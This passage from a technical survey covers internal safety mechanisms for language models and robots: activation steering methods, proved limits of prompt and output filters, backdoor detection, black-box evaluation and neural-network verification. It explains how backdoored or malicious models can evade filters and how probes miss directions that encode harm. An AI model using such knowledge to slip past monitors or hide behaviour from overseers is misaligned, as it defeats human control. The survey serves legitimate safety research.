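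This guarantee holds for every prompt, including one an attacker wrote, and requires no model of what the layers do. Ideally one would choose the corrections for all layers jointly, since a change at one layer alters what the next one receives. That joint problem has no closed formula, so Cheng and Amo Alonso compute the correction separately for each layer after the eighth. The hidden state at each edited layer still ends up in its region, but the corrections are no longer guaranteed to be as small as possible in total.

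The right-angle argument also shows a weakness in the method. The direction (4, −3) is at right angles to (3, 4), so moving along it leaves the score unchanged: $3\cdot4+4\cdot(-3)=0$. Ten steps of (4, −3) lead from (1.4, 0.2) to (41.4, −29.8), where the score is still 5. If the network encodes some harm along (4, −3), the probe cannot detect it and the projection will never correct it. A linear probe on Llama 2 7B constrains only one of 4,096 independent directions.

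### Adding more probes

A second probe with weights (4, −3) would close the gap in the two-number example. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, extend this idea to larger networks with a method called SaP, short for Safety Polytope. An encoder, consisting of one linear layer that then sets negative values to zero, turns the hidden state $x$ into features $z=g(x)$. The safe set is the region where the features satisfy $K$ linear constraints at once. In the notation of *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), it is

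$$S=\bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\{\,z : \varphi_k^\top z\le \xi_k\,\}$$

where $\varphi_k$ holds the weights of the $k$th constraint and $\xi_k$ is its limit. Each constraint forms one face of the polytope.

Chen and colleagues took the idea from a theorem that Lindner and colleagues proved in 2024 about learning constraints from demonstrations. If several policies are known to be safe and each safety cost is a linear function of the features, then every mixture of those policies is safe too. Safe examples alone are therefore enough to build a region that contains only safe behaviour. But the algorithm that finds the faces of this region takes time that grows like $N^{d/2}$ for $N$ examples with $d$ features, and for hidden states of 4,096 numbers the exponent is 2,048.

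SaP therefore trains the polytope as a classifier. Training pushes safe examples inside all the faces and unsafe examples outside at least one, with a margin. This is feasible, but it loses the original guarantee, because the trained polytope may include unsafe states that are unlike any of the training examples.

To correct a hidden state, SaP looks for the nearest one whose features lie in the polytope. An exact solution would be in the safe set by definition. Because the encoder rules out a simple formula, the program takes a few gradient steps on a version of the problem that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, and it may stop before the state reaches that set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory. They say existing results on how many examples it takes to learn a polytope rest on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice.

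Adding faces also shrinks the blind spot only slowly. Thirty linear constraints on 4,096 numbers leave at least 4,066 independent directions in which no score changes. SaP's encoder makes these directions curve, but there are still at least 4,066 of them near any given hidden state. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of extra faces levelled off at around 30.

### Learned barriers

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replace the flat faces with curved ones and SaP's gradient steps with a formula. Their method, BarrierSteer, treats a safety classifier on the hidden states as a control barrier function (CBF). Each barrier $b_k$ is a neural network with five layers that turns a hidden state into one number, which should be nonnegative for safe states. By default there are four such networks, trained to minimize

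$$\sum_{x\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_k \big[-b_k(x)\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda\sum_{x\ \text{unsafe}}\Big[\min_k b_k(x)+\varepsilon\Big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term penalizes a safe state that any barrier rates as unsafe. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes an unsafe state unless at least one barrier falls to $-\varepsilon$ or lower.

The labels come from a classifier that judges whole replies, and every token in a reply gets the reply's label. Even "the" and "and" are labelled unsafe when they appear in an unsafe reply, because the hidden state at each token also carries information about the text before it. For Llama 2 7B, this produced 2.75 million labelled hidden states, about 100,000 of them unsafe, from only 320 harmful behaviours. Those states are far from independent, so one can't treat them as 2.75 million random tests of the barrier.

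While the model writes, BarrierSteer edits the hidden state at layer 20. Let $x_t$ be that state at token $t$, so that $x_t-x_{t-1}$ is the movement since the previous token. If any barrier is negative at $x_t$, the method looks for the nearest movement $u$ that meets the CBF condition:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u-(x_t-x_{t-1})\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b_k(x_t)^\top u\ge-\gamma\,b_k(x_t)\ \text{ for all } k$$

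It then replaces $x_t$ with $x'_t=x_{t-1}+u^*$. The quadratic program that gives $u^*$ is the same one that filters a robot's commands, with the hidden state in place of the robot's position.

The program has a closed-form solution for one or two constraints, so Tran and colleagues merge all the barriers into one with a formula known as log-sum-exp:

$$B(x)=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\kappa\,b_k(x)}$$

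The result, $B$, is a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest $b_k$ (barriers of 0.5 and 0.2 with $\kappa=10$ give 0.195). So if $B$ is nonnegative, every barrier is too, and keeping the hidden state in the merged set also keeps it in each of the original sets.

A small $\kappa$ makes the merged barrier very strict. Tran and colleagues use $\kappa=0.01$ to combine 14 barriers for different kinds of harm. If all 14 barriers are zero, $B$ is about −264, and if they are all equal, each must reach about 264 for $B$ to be nonnegative. The merging step is still valid, but a state that is mildly safe by every barrier can lie far outside the set that the theorem protects.

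Theorem 1 in *Barrier Steering* covers states on both sides of the boundary. If $B(x)\ge0$, the update preserves this "locally", meaning for a short step along which the first-order approximation holds. If $B(x)<0$, the violation $V=-B$ shrinks exponentially, so that after one step

$$V(x')\le e^{-\gamma}\,V(x)$$

### Moving freely in any direction

The robot in the previous section needed a barrier that took its speed into account, because its brakes have limits. BarrierSteer avoids this difficulty by assuming $\dot x=u$, which means that the hidden state can move in any direction at any speed. The condition is then easy to meet. One movement that always works is

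$$u=-\gamma\,b(x)\,\frac{\nabla b(x)}{\|\nabla b(x)\|^2}$$

as long as the gradient is not zero. At a point outside the safe set where the gradient does vanish, the quadratic program has no solution, and Theorem 1 takes for granted that it has one. A merged barrier can have such points when two barriers pull in opposite directions with equal weight.

The assumption is realistic for the edited layer, since a program can overwrite a hidden state with any numbers. It is less realistic for how the text develops, because the network computes the next token's hidden state from the whole text so far, and that state can be far from the last one. BarrierSteer handles this by checking again at every token. The edit may also produce a hidden state that no prompt would produce, and nobody has proved anything about how the later layers or the barrier behave on such states.

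Theorem 1 requires almost nothing of the barrier, because any smooth function with a nonzero gradient satisfies its condition. If someone trained the barriers to separate replies that mention fish from replies that don't, the theorem would still hold, and the hidden state would move reliably towards the fish-free set. The result's relevance to safety therefore comes entirely from the classifier, which is much larger than a linear probe. BarrierSteer's four networks have about 23.6 million weights in total, even for a model as small as Qwen2-1.5B.

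Tran and colleagues write that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee, because the training data are finite and because later layers can still produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the barrier classifies as safe.

### What a rate constant of 0.01 promises

In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues set the rate constant $\gamma$ to 0.01. Since $e^{-0.01}$ is about 0.990, Theorem 1 guarantees that the violation of a state outside the safe set will shrink by about 1% per token. At that rate, halving the violation takes about 69 tokens. After a 200-token reply, 13.5% of it would remain, and the bound never reaches zero. According to the paper's appendix, one update does not necessarily bring the state inside the safe set.

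In the two-number example, this is much weaker than a projection. The limit of 5 corresponds to the barrier $b(x)=5-3x_1-4x_2$, which is −5 at the state (2, 1). If the previous token had the same hidden state, the program only requires the score to fall by $0.01\cdot5=0.05$. It moves the state to (1.994, 0.992), which lowers the score from 10 to 9.95, whereas LiSeCo would lower it to 5 in one step.

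BarrierSteer can do much better than its theorem guarantees when the previous state was safe. Suppose the previous token's hidden state was (1, 0), with a score of 3, and the network then jumps to (2, 1). The update starts from the previous state, cancels the whole increase in the score, and lowers the score by the required further 0.05. The new state is (1.154, −0.128), with a score of 2.95, well inside the safe set. This may partly explain why such a small rate constant can have large effects in experiments.

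It also means that the proof and the program don't quite match. In the proof, the movement starts at the state where the barrier and its gradient are computed, but the program computes them at $x_t$ and starts the movement at $x_{t-1}$. Tran and colleagues assume that the two states are close enough for a first-order approximation. The gradient is the same at both states if the barrier is flat, as in the example, but if the barrier is curved, the gradient at $x_t$ may point the wrong way for a step that starts at $x_{t-1}$.

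A larger rate constant guarantees a faster reduction in the violation, with a bound of 63% per token at $\gamma=1$. However, the larger corrections also interfere more with the model's normal operation.

### Planning across layers

LiSeCo corrects each layer without accounting for how later layers will change the correction, so its corrections can be larger than necessary. Suppose a layer triples any change to its input, and the goal is to shift its output by 6. A single correction after the layer has to be 6. Corrections of 1.8 before the layer and 0.6 after it achieve the same shift, because $3\cdot1.8+0.6=6$.

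Skifstad and colleagues plan such corrections with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory. It assumes that small deviations from a reference path pass through each layer in a linear way:

$$\delta_{k+1}\approx A_k\,\delta_k+u_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the deviation at layer $k$, $u_k$ is the correction and $A_k$ is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. The regulator works backwards from the last layer to find the corrections that minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. The actual correction at layer $k$ is

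$$u_k=(\beta_k^*-v_k^\top x_k)\,K_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the direction that represents a feature such as toxicity, $\beta_k^*$ is the target score along it, and the matrix $K_k$ comes from the backward calculation. The correction grows with the distance to the target, but the regulator weighs reaching the target against the size of the correction. Unlike LiSeCo's projection, it does not force the score into a range.

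Computing Jacobians for every new prompt would be slow, so the method computes them once and reuses them. This works to the extent that a layer's Jacobians are similar across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. For unrelated prompts, alignment reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in between. Even for prompts on a single topic, it reached only about 0.5 in the middle layers. This is awkward for steering because probes usually detect concepts such as toxicity best in those layers.

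The theorem accounts for such errors by bounding how far the hidden state can drift from the reference path:

$$\|\delta_k\|\le\|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\|+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\Big(\|\varepsilon_i\|+\frac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)$$

Each $\Phi$ measures how much of an earlier error remains at layer $k$ after the controller has acted. The term $\varepsilon_i$ accounts for the fact that the reference path is an average over many prompts, which the network wouldn't follow exactly. $L_i$ measures how strongly layer $i$ curves away from its linear approximation. If the controller halves deviations at each layer and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the total from these errors stays below 0.2. If deviations instead grow by 10% per layer, the total reaches 5.7 after 20 layers. A corollary gives a similar bound for the feature score.

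This bound does not amount to a guarantee for a running model. The true $L_i$ is unknown, so Skifstad and colleagues estimate it from the largest curvature seen in a sample of runs. Ten test runs stayed within the resulting bound, but a new prompt could exceed it. The theorem also assumes that the controller responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, whereas the formula for $u_k$ uses only the part along the feature direction. The bound would have to be derived again for that controller, and it would still cover only hidden states and feature scores, not the generated text.

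### From the score to the text

All of these proofs stop before the step from "the probe's score is in range" to "the text is safe". LiSeCo's appendix contains a lemma on what would be enough to take it. Let $a$ be the function that scores the finished output, such as a toxicity classifier. The probe $f_t$ at layer $t$ has to satisfy

$$f_t(x)=a\big(\ell_T(\cdots\ell_{t+1}(x))\big)\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathbb{R}^d$$

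The probe must give the same result as running the remaining layers and scoring the output, for every possible hidden state. If it does, and the next layer only receives states from the allowed region, the output's score is also in the allowed range. The projection ensures the second condition. The first would require a weighted sum and one fixed function to reproduce the rest of the network exactly, and Cheng and Amo Alonso say that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice.

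High accuracy on test data doesn't establish the condition either. Suppose the true score in the two-number example is $7x_1+x_2$, while the probe computes $3x_1+4x_2$. The two agree whenever $4x_1=3x_2$, as at (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4). If all the training and test examples lie on that line, the probe makes no errors on them. But the projection moves the hidden state (2, 1), which is off the line, to (1.4, 0.2), where the probe's score is 5 and the true score is 10.

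Something like this may have happened when Cheng and Amo Alonso used LiSeCo to make English prompts continue in Spanish. They trained the probes only on English and Spanish sentences. When the prompts were computer code, Gemma 2 2B's output had an average probability of only 0.29 of being Spanish, even though the projection had kept the probe scores at the edited layers in range. On unfamiliar prompts, the model often wrote in French or Portuguese instead, which the probes had not been trained to distinguish from Spanish.

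A weaker condition is also enough. If the probe never underestimates the true score by more than $\varepsilon$, the designer can lower the limit by $\varepsilon$ and keep the guarantee. This bound only has to hold for hidden states that the edited network can reach, but it must hold for all of them, including those an attacker might find, so testing a sample of ordinary prompts cannot prove it.

The lemma also simplifies how a model writes. The last layer produces a vector, but the toxicity classifier needs text, which the system generates by sampling one token at a time from the model's probabilities. A proof about the reply would have to cover every pass through the model, since tokens that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful answer. The classifier is also a neural network trained on human judgements, so even if the lemma's condition held exactly, the guarantee would apply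 to the classifier's score, which people could still disagree with.

For a robot, the function $a$ would have to score a motion, and a motion's safety depends on the robot's surroundings. The same seven-number action from a vision-language-action model (VLA) might be harmless two metres from a person and dangerous at two centimetres. The hidden state contains only what the network has inferred from its camera image. A proof that an edited hidden state leads to a safe motion would need the lemma's condition and most of what an output filter needs, such as an accurate state estimate. An engineer with all that and a safe fallback could already build a filter that checks the motion directly.

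## Proved limits of filters and of internal features

The proofs in the last two sections give conditions under which a safety mechanism works, but other proofs show that some mechanisms cannot work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filters outside a language model cannot always catch harmful prompts or replies, and concludes that safety requires access to the inside of the model. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) calculates how much a safety mechanism loses when it decides from a few features of the hidden state. Neither result is a general argument for or against working inside the model, although the first seems to favour it and the second seems to count against it.

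### The filtering theorems

Ball and colleagues consider an untrusted language model with filters around it. A prompt filter reads the user's prompt and passes it on or rejects it. An output filter reads the prompt and the reply, then decides whether to release the reply. A mitigation filter can also rewrite the prompt, using edits from a permitted class that should preserve its meaning. The filters' designers have only black-box access, so they can send the model prompts and see its replies but not its weights or hidden states. Because a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless, each filter must also accept nearly all prompts from a source that stands in for ordinary users.

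The theorems assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can read. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set number of steps to solve, and extra processors don't help because each step needs the previous step's result. Cryptographers generally believe that all three exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof that one-way functions exist would settle whether P equals NP.

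| Type of filter | Assumption | Filters that fail | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Time-lock puzzles | Those much faster than the model | A malicious model |
| Prompt | One-way functions | All efficient ones | A secret key shared by model and user |
| Prompt | Public-key encryption | All efficient ones | A public key belonging to the model |
| Output | Time-lock puzzles | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | A malicious model and a harm that nobody can check in time |
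| Mitigation | Watermarks that survive the permitted edits | All efficient ones | A secret key shared by model and user |

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

The first row is the main result. For any language model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a modified model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the modified model produce harmful replies. On innocent prompts, the modified model almost always behaves like the original. No prompt filter that runs within a certain time limit can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones, so any such filter that rejects the adversarial prompts must also reject the innocent ones.

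The general reason is that a prompt's harmfulness depends on what the model will compute from it. A filter with much less time cannot finish that computation, so it must rely on a quicker check. Similarly, someone with ten seconds to compare two chess positions may judge them equally good even though one is a forced loss in thirty moves. A quick look at a chess position is still better than guessing, but the cryptographic assumptions imply that for some problems a quick check is barely better than guessing.

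To study output filters, Ball and colleagues introduce a harmfulness measure that scores each reply, with zero for a benign one. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it while running. They prove that for some model and some such measure, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. Their informal example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They add that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine.

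The mitigation theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, but not mechanisms that discard the model's reply and substitute a fixed safe one, as a backup controller would.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems prove only that such models exist. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, stress that the malicious model is a specially built wrapper around an honest one. The theorems therefore do not show that anyone can defeat the filters around an honestly trained model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) address this limit in the conference version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They argue that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. The 2025 version also cites a 2016 theft in which attackers took more than 60 million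 dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

The main theorem also rules out only filters that are much faster than the model. If the model spends $t$ steps on each token, the theorem rules out filters whose running time is far below $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some unspecified $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the model spent a trillion steps, only filters that spend far fewer than a million would be certain to fail. A guard model one tenth the size of the main model is slower than that, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability, which may be good advice but goes further than the proof.

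Ball and colleagues also use their results against a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the guardrail has to be as capable. Their objection assumes that judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it, but it often takes less, as in Sha's sorting example. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem does not rule out filters as powerful as the system they guard, although adversarial inputs might conceivably fool those too.

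### Would access to the inside help?

Even if filters outside the model fail, acting on hidden states may not work either. Ball and colleagues mention a follow-up in which Fairoze and colleagues obtained harmful replies from several commercial chatbots whose models had safety training.

Access to the weights does not always help a filter. If the model and the user share a secret key, someone who can read the weights might find the key. But the main theorem covers every sufficiently fast prompt filter, including one with a complete description of the model, because the filter is limited by computing time, which access to the weights does not increase.

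A probe is in a better position because it reads hidden states that the model has already computed. Even if the model spends a trillion steps working out what a prompt means, the probe can get the result by computing a weighted sum, so the speed limit doesn't apply to it. It still has to recognize the harmful request in whatever form the model represents it, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will. The harm also has to be represented in the hidden states. A model that excludes clients on purpose may represent that purpose there, but if the exclusion is an unforeseen side effect, there may be nothing for a probe to find.

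*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender with full access to a function can detect a backdoor. An attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly chosen input called the trigger, and modifies the function to give a different answer on that input. The original and modified functions may disagree on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the modified function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it has. The defender has the complete description of the function, so it can inspect every intermediate value.

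With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given class can produce every possible pattern of answers. But for general circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss. They assume that one-way functions exist, as well as a strong kind of obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. A neural network on a digital computer is such a circuit, so full access to hidden states cannot guarantee efficient detection for every network an adversary might build. Networks that come out of ordinary training may be much easier to inspect.

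In simpler functions, such as decision trees, a defender can detect backdoor triggers by inspecting the internals. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. A random input has a one in $2^{30}$ (about a billion) chance of reaching any particular leaf 30 questions deep, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one random input in a million to leaves at least that deep. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the modified one. The trigger is random, so it almost certainly reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree and therefore a deep one in the modified tree. The defender can detect this by checking how deep the input went, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

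Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a more favourable theorem about internal access, though for testing before deployment. Suppose a model behaves differently on trigger inputs, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones, and let $L$ be the difference in average loss. After $m$ random tests that show only outputs, any estimate of the real risk has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

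$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If triggers make up one in 10,000 inputs during testing and half of inputs in use, and $L=1$, the error in the estimated risk after 1,000 tests is at least 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

This comparison overstates the advantage of probes, because Srivastava allows only the evaluator with the probe to draw samples from real use. An evaluator who could score the model's outputs on such samples would reach the same accuracy with about 740 of them and no probe. The theorem also takes the probe's quality as given, which is the hard part in practice.

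### Why a collision filter escapes

The output theorem applies only to harms that the filter cannot evaluate. For the robot approaching a wall, the filter can work out whether a command is acceptable from the measured distance and the commanded speed. The network that chose the command may have done far more computation than the filter could repeat, but the robot's motion depends only on the command and the physical situation. Finding the safe set can also take a lot of computation, but engineers do that beforehand.

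The prompt theorem doesn't apply either, because the filter acts after the command arrives and doesn't predict from an instruction what the robot will do.

The filter still depends on its assumptions about sensors, dynamics and brakes, and it avoids the proved limits only for the hazard it measures. A robot arm can hand a patient the wrong medicine while keeping every joint within its allowed range. The joint angles are the same for either bottle, so a filter against this error would need another way to recognize the bottle, probably a learned one.

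### When two requests look the same

In the filtering theorems, harmful and harmless prompts differ in ways that a filter could detect with enough time. Li and Shen study a problem that more computing power cannot solve, because a controller receives identical inputs in situations that call for different actions.

Their controller chooses whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline or assist. Each choice has a loss between 0 and 1 in each situation, and the controller's risk is its average loss. They compare four risks:

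$$R_{\text{full}}\;\le\;R_Z^*\;\le\;R_{\mathcal D}\;\le\;R_{\hat\delta}$$

$R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest possible risk with full information: the situation, the policy that governs it and the recorded evidence. $R_Z^*$ is the lowest possible risk for a controller that receives only the features $Z$. $R_{\mathcal D}$ is the lowest risk within a restricted family of rules, such as linear ones, and $R_{\hat\delta}$ is the risk of the rule that training actually produced. The total excess loss splits into three gaps:

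$$R_{\hat\delta}-R_{\text{full}}=\underbrace{(R_Z^*-R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\mathcal D}-R_Z^*)}_{\text{accessibility gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\hat\delta}-R_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{fitting gap}}$$

The features are decision-sufficient if the information gap is zero. In one test with 16 features from the language model Qwen2.5, the four risks were 0.338, 0.398, 0.444 and 0.466. The information gap was therefore 0.060, the accessibility gap 0.047 (from unrounded values) and the fitting gap 0.022. Letting the rules also use interactions between pairs of features cut the accessibility gap to 0.007. In a separate comparison, fitting on 144 situations instead of 16 reduced the fitting gap from 0.130 to zero. Neither change can reduce the information gap.

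Li and Shen take their features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the main tests, the controller learns whether each of two selected features is on or off, and it may also receive the text of the policy. The following two requests to SmolLM2, an open language model with 1.7 billion weights, fall under the same policy, and both selected features are off in each case:

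| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller assists with the first request and declines the second, for an average loss of $(0+0.100)/2=0.050$. If it can't distinguish them, it has to treat both the same way, and the best it can do is decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The information gap is therefore 0.2625. Choosing at random wouldn't help, because the expected loss would be a weighted average of the losses in the bottom row. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

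The test used 96 situations from eight policy areas that had played no part in selecting the features. Two people independently rated SmolLM2's replies for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. Even with the policy text supplied, the information gap was 0.1166 for one autoencoder and 0.1082 for another trained from a different random start. Without the policy text, the gaps were 0.1484 and 0.1334. In an earlier sample of 80 situations, some from areas used to select the features, the gaps were only about 0.035 with the policy supplied. These are differences in ratings, not in the probability of an unsafe reply. On the safety ratings alone, the gaps for the 96 situations were 0.0521 and 0.0312.

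Checking situations two at a time can miss such a conflict. Suppose the best actions are to ask or assist in one situation, to ask or decline in another, and to decline or assist in a third. Each pair of situations shares a best action, but no action is best in all three. Li and Shen prove that with three possible actions, every conflict contains a conflicting pair or triple, so checking pairs and triples is enough. They demonstrated the three-way conflict with constructed losses. The one candidate they found in natural language was not confirmed when they repeated the test.

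### Selected features and whole hidden states

On these ratings, neither more training nor a better rule could fix a controller that receives only the policy and those two features. The same reasoning applies to other mechanisms. LiSeCo's projection depends on one probe score per layer, so it makes the same correction to any two hidden states with equal scores. An output filter also lacks information it needs if it receives the reply but has no record of whether the user is authorized to see it.

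Li and Shen compare only the full situation with the final two bits, so the results do not show where the information was lost. It could have been missing from SmolLM2's hidden states, the autoencoder could have lost it, or it could have disappeared when Li and Shen kept two features and reduced each to on or off. Two bits can label all three actions, so an encoder designed for this decision could close the gap. Li and Shen instead ranked the features one by one, and two features that do well separately may carry much the same information.

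The information-gap calculation can't easily settle the matter for whole hidden states. The gap shrinks as the controller receives more features, and it often reaches zero. But once every situation in the sample has its own combination of features, a rule can just list the best action for each. A hidden state contains thousands of precise numbers, so two different requests will almost never produce the same one. The gap on any finite sample would therefore almost always be zero, even if no rule that could be learned from the sample worked on new requests.

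## Checking safety mechanisms by machine

Formal verification tools check that a program or a mathematical model has a stated property for every allowed input. The difficulty depends on what the tool has to examine. For the robot that drives towards a wall, the tool has to examine a switching rule, a backup controller that brakes, and a two-variable model of the motion. For a steered language model, it has to examine the probe, the edit and every layer after the edit. In Llama 2 7B, 12 layers with about 2.4 billion weights in total follow BarrierSteer's edit.

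### Proving a filter and generating its monitor

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover developed at Carnegie Mellon University, handles hybrid systems, which combine decisions at particular moments with continuous motion in between. Engineers write the system as a short program that contains differential equations. With $d$ as the distance to the wall and $v$ as the speed, the program for the robot repeats two steps:

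1. If $d\ge 0.1v+0.01+(v+0.2)^2/4$, pick any acceleration $a$ from −2 to 2 m/s². Otherwise set $a=-2$.
2. Let the robot move for at most 0.1 seconds with $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=a$, without rolling backwards.

In the formal model, the phrase "pick any acceleration" represents the primary controller, even if that controller is a neural network with billions of weights.

The claim is that a robot that starts with $4d\ge v^2$ never hits the wall. To prove it, one shows that every cycle keeps $I=4d-v^2$ from becoming negative. Under full braking,

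$$\dot I=4(-v)-2v(-2)=0$$

so $I$ stays the same. If the primary controller chooses the acceleration, $I$ falls fastest at full power, and after 0.1 seconds it equals $4d-0.4v-0.04-(v+0.2)^2$. The condition in step 1 is exactly what keeps this expression from being negative. At 4 m/s it gives the 4.82 metres of the Simplex example, but the proof covers every speed and distance at once. Engineers can also leave the braking power and the cycle time as symbols, and then one proof covers many robots.

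KeYmaera X breaks such arguments into small logical steps, and a core of roughly 2,000 lines of code checks each step. A bug elsewhere in the prover can make a proof fail, but it can't make the core accept an invalid one. The exception is the final inequalities, which the prover sends to a separate solver for real arithmetic that users also have to trust.

ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives a runtime monitor from the proved model to check whether the real robot behaves like the model. The monitor is a formula about two successive measurements, and it is true only if the model allows the change from one to the other. On the wet floor described earlier, where the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the backup takes over at 4.2 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts a speed of 4.0 m/s but the robot is moving at 4.05 m/s, so the formula is false and the monitor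 raises an alarm.

By then the robot needs about 5.5 metres to stop and has only 4.0. The monitor can show that the proof no longer applies, but it can't make the robot brake harder. It would have been more useful during gentle braking earlier in the trip. It also needs a tolerance for sensor noise, and a difference of 0.05 m/s might fall within it.

### Checking every state of a shield

A computer can check every state in a shield's finite model. The cart from the earlier example has 6 permitted cells and 3 speeds, so it has 18 states. The shield's computation removes one of them. The other 17 have 40 possible moves, and the shield permits 33 of those.

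Someone who doesn't trust the program that computed the shield can check the result separately. Each of the 33 permitted moves must lead to one of the 17 states, and each of those states must have at least one permitted move. If both conditions hold, a cart that starts in one of these states can stay on the track forever. The check takes a few minutes by hand or a few lines of code.

Machine checking becomes difficult when there are many states. Ten such carts sharing a track network have $18^{10}$ joint states, about 3.6 trillion. Tools can sometimes represent large groups of states compactly, but this depends on how regular the problem is.

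### Carrying bounds through a neural network

Verifiers cannot list every state of a neural network with continuous inputs, so they carry a whole set of inputs through the layers and calculate bounds on the output.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, with $x_1$ between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 2 and 3. A linear layer computes $z_1=x_1-x_2$ and $z_2=x_2-x_1$. To find the largest possible $z_1$, take the top of the range for $x_1$ and the bottom for $x_2$, and do the reverse for the smallest:

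$$z_1\in[1-3,\;3-2]=[-2,\,1],\qquad z_2\in[2-3,\;3-1]=[-1,\,2]$$

A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then turns the two ranges into $[0,1]$ and $[0,2]$. If the network's danger score $y$ is the sum of the two results, $y$ lies between 0 and 3.

This isn't enough to prove that the score stays below 2.5, although it does. Since $z_2=-z_1$, the two ReLU outputs can't both be positive, and the highest possible score is 2. The interval calculation doesn't capture this connection because it treats $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately.

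Linear bounds keep it. Over a range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the ReLU's graph lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints. Here this gives

$$y\;\le\;\frac{z_1+2}{3}+\frac{2(z_2+1)}{3}\;=\;\frac{4-z_1}{3}\;\le\;2$$

and the property is proved. When linear bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into one case with $z_1\ge0$ and another with $z_1<0$. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the error disappears. But every split can double the number of cases, and splitting on 50 neurons could produce about a quadrillion.

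### What current tools can verify

The organizers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, run neural network verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting, as the best tools generally do. The runner-up solved 3,108 problems, and its two developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

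Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, break down the same tool's results from the year before:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stability in part of the state space | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Safety and invariance in the whole state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
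| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for similar sentences | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after slight changes to an image | 125 | 0 | 75 |
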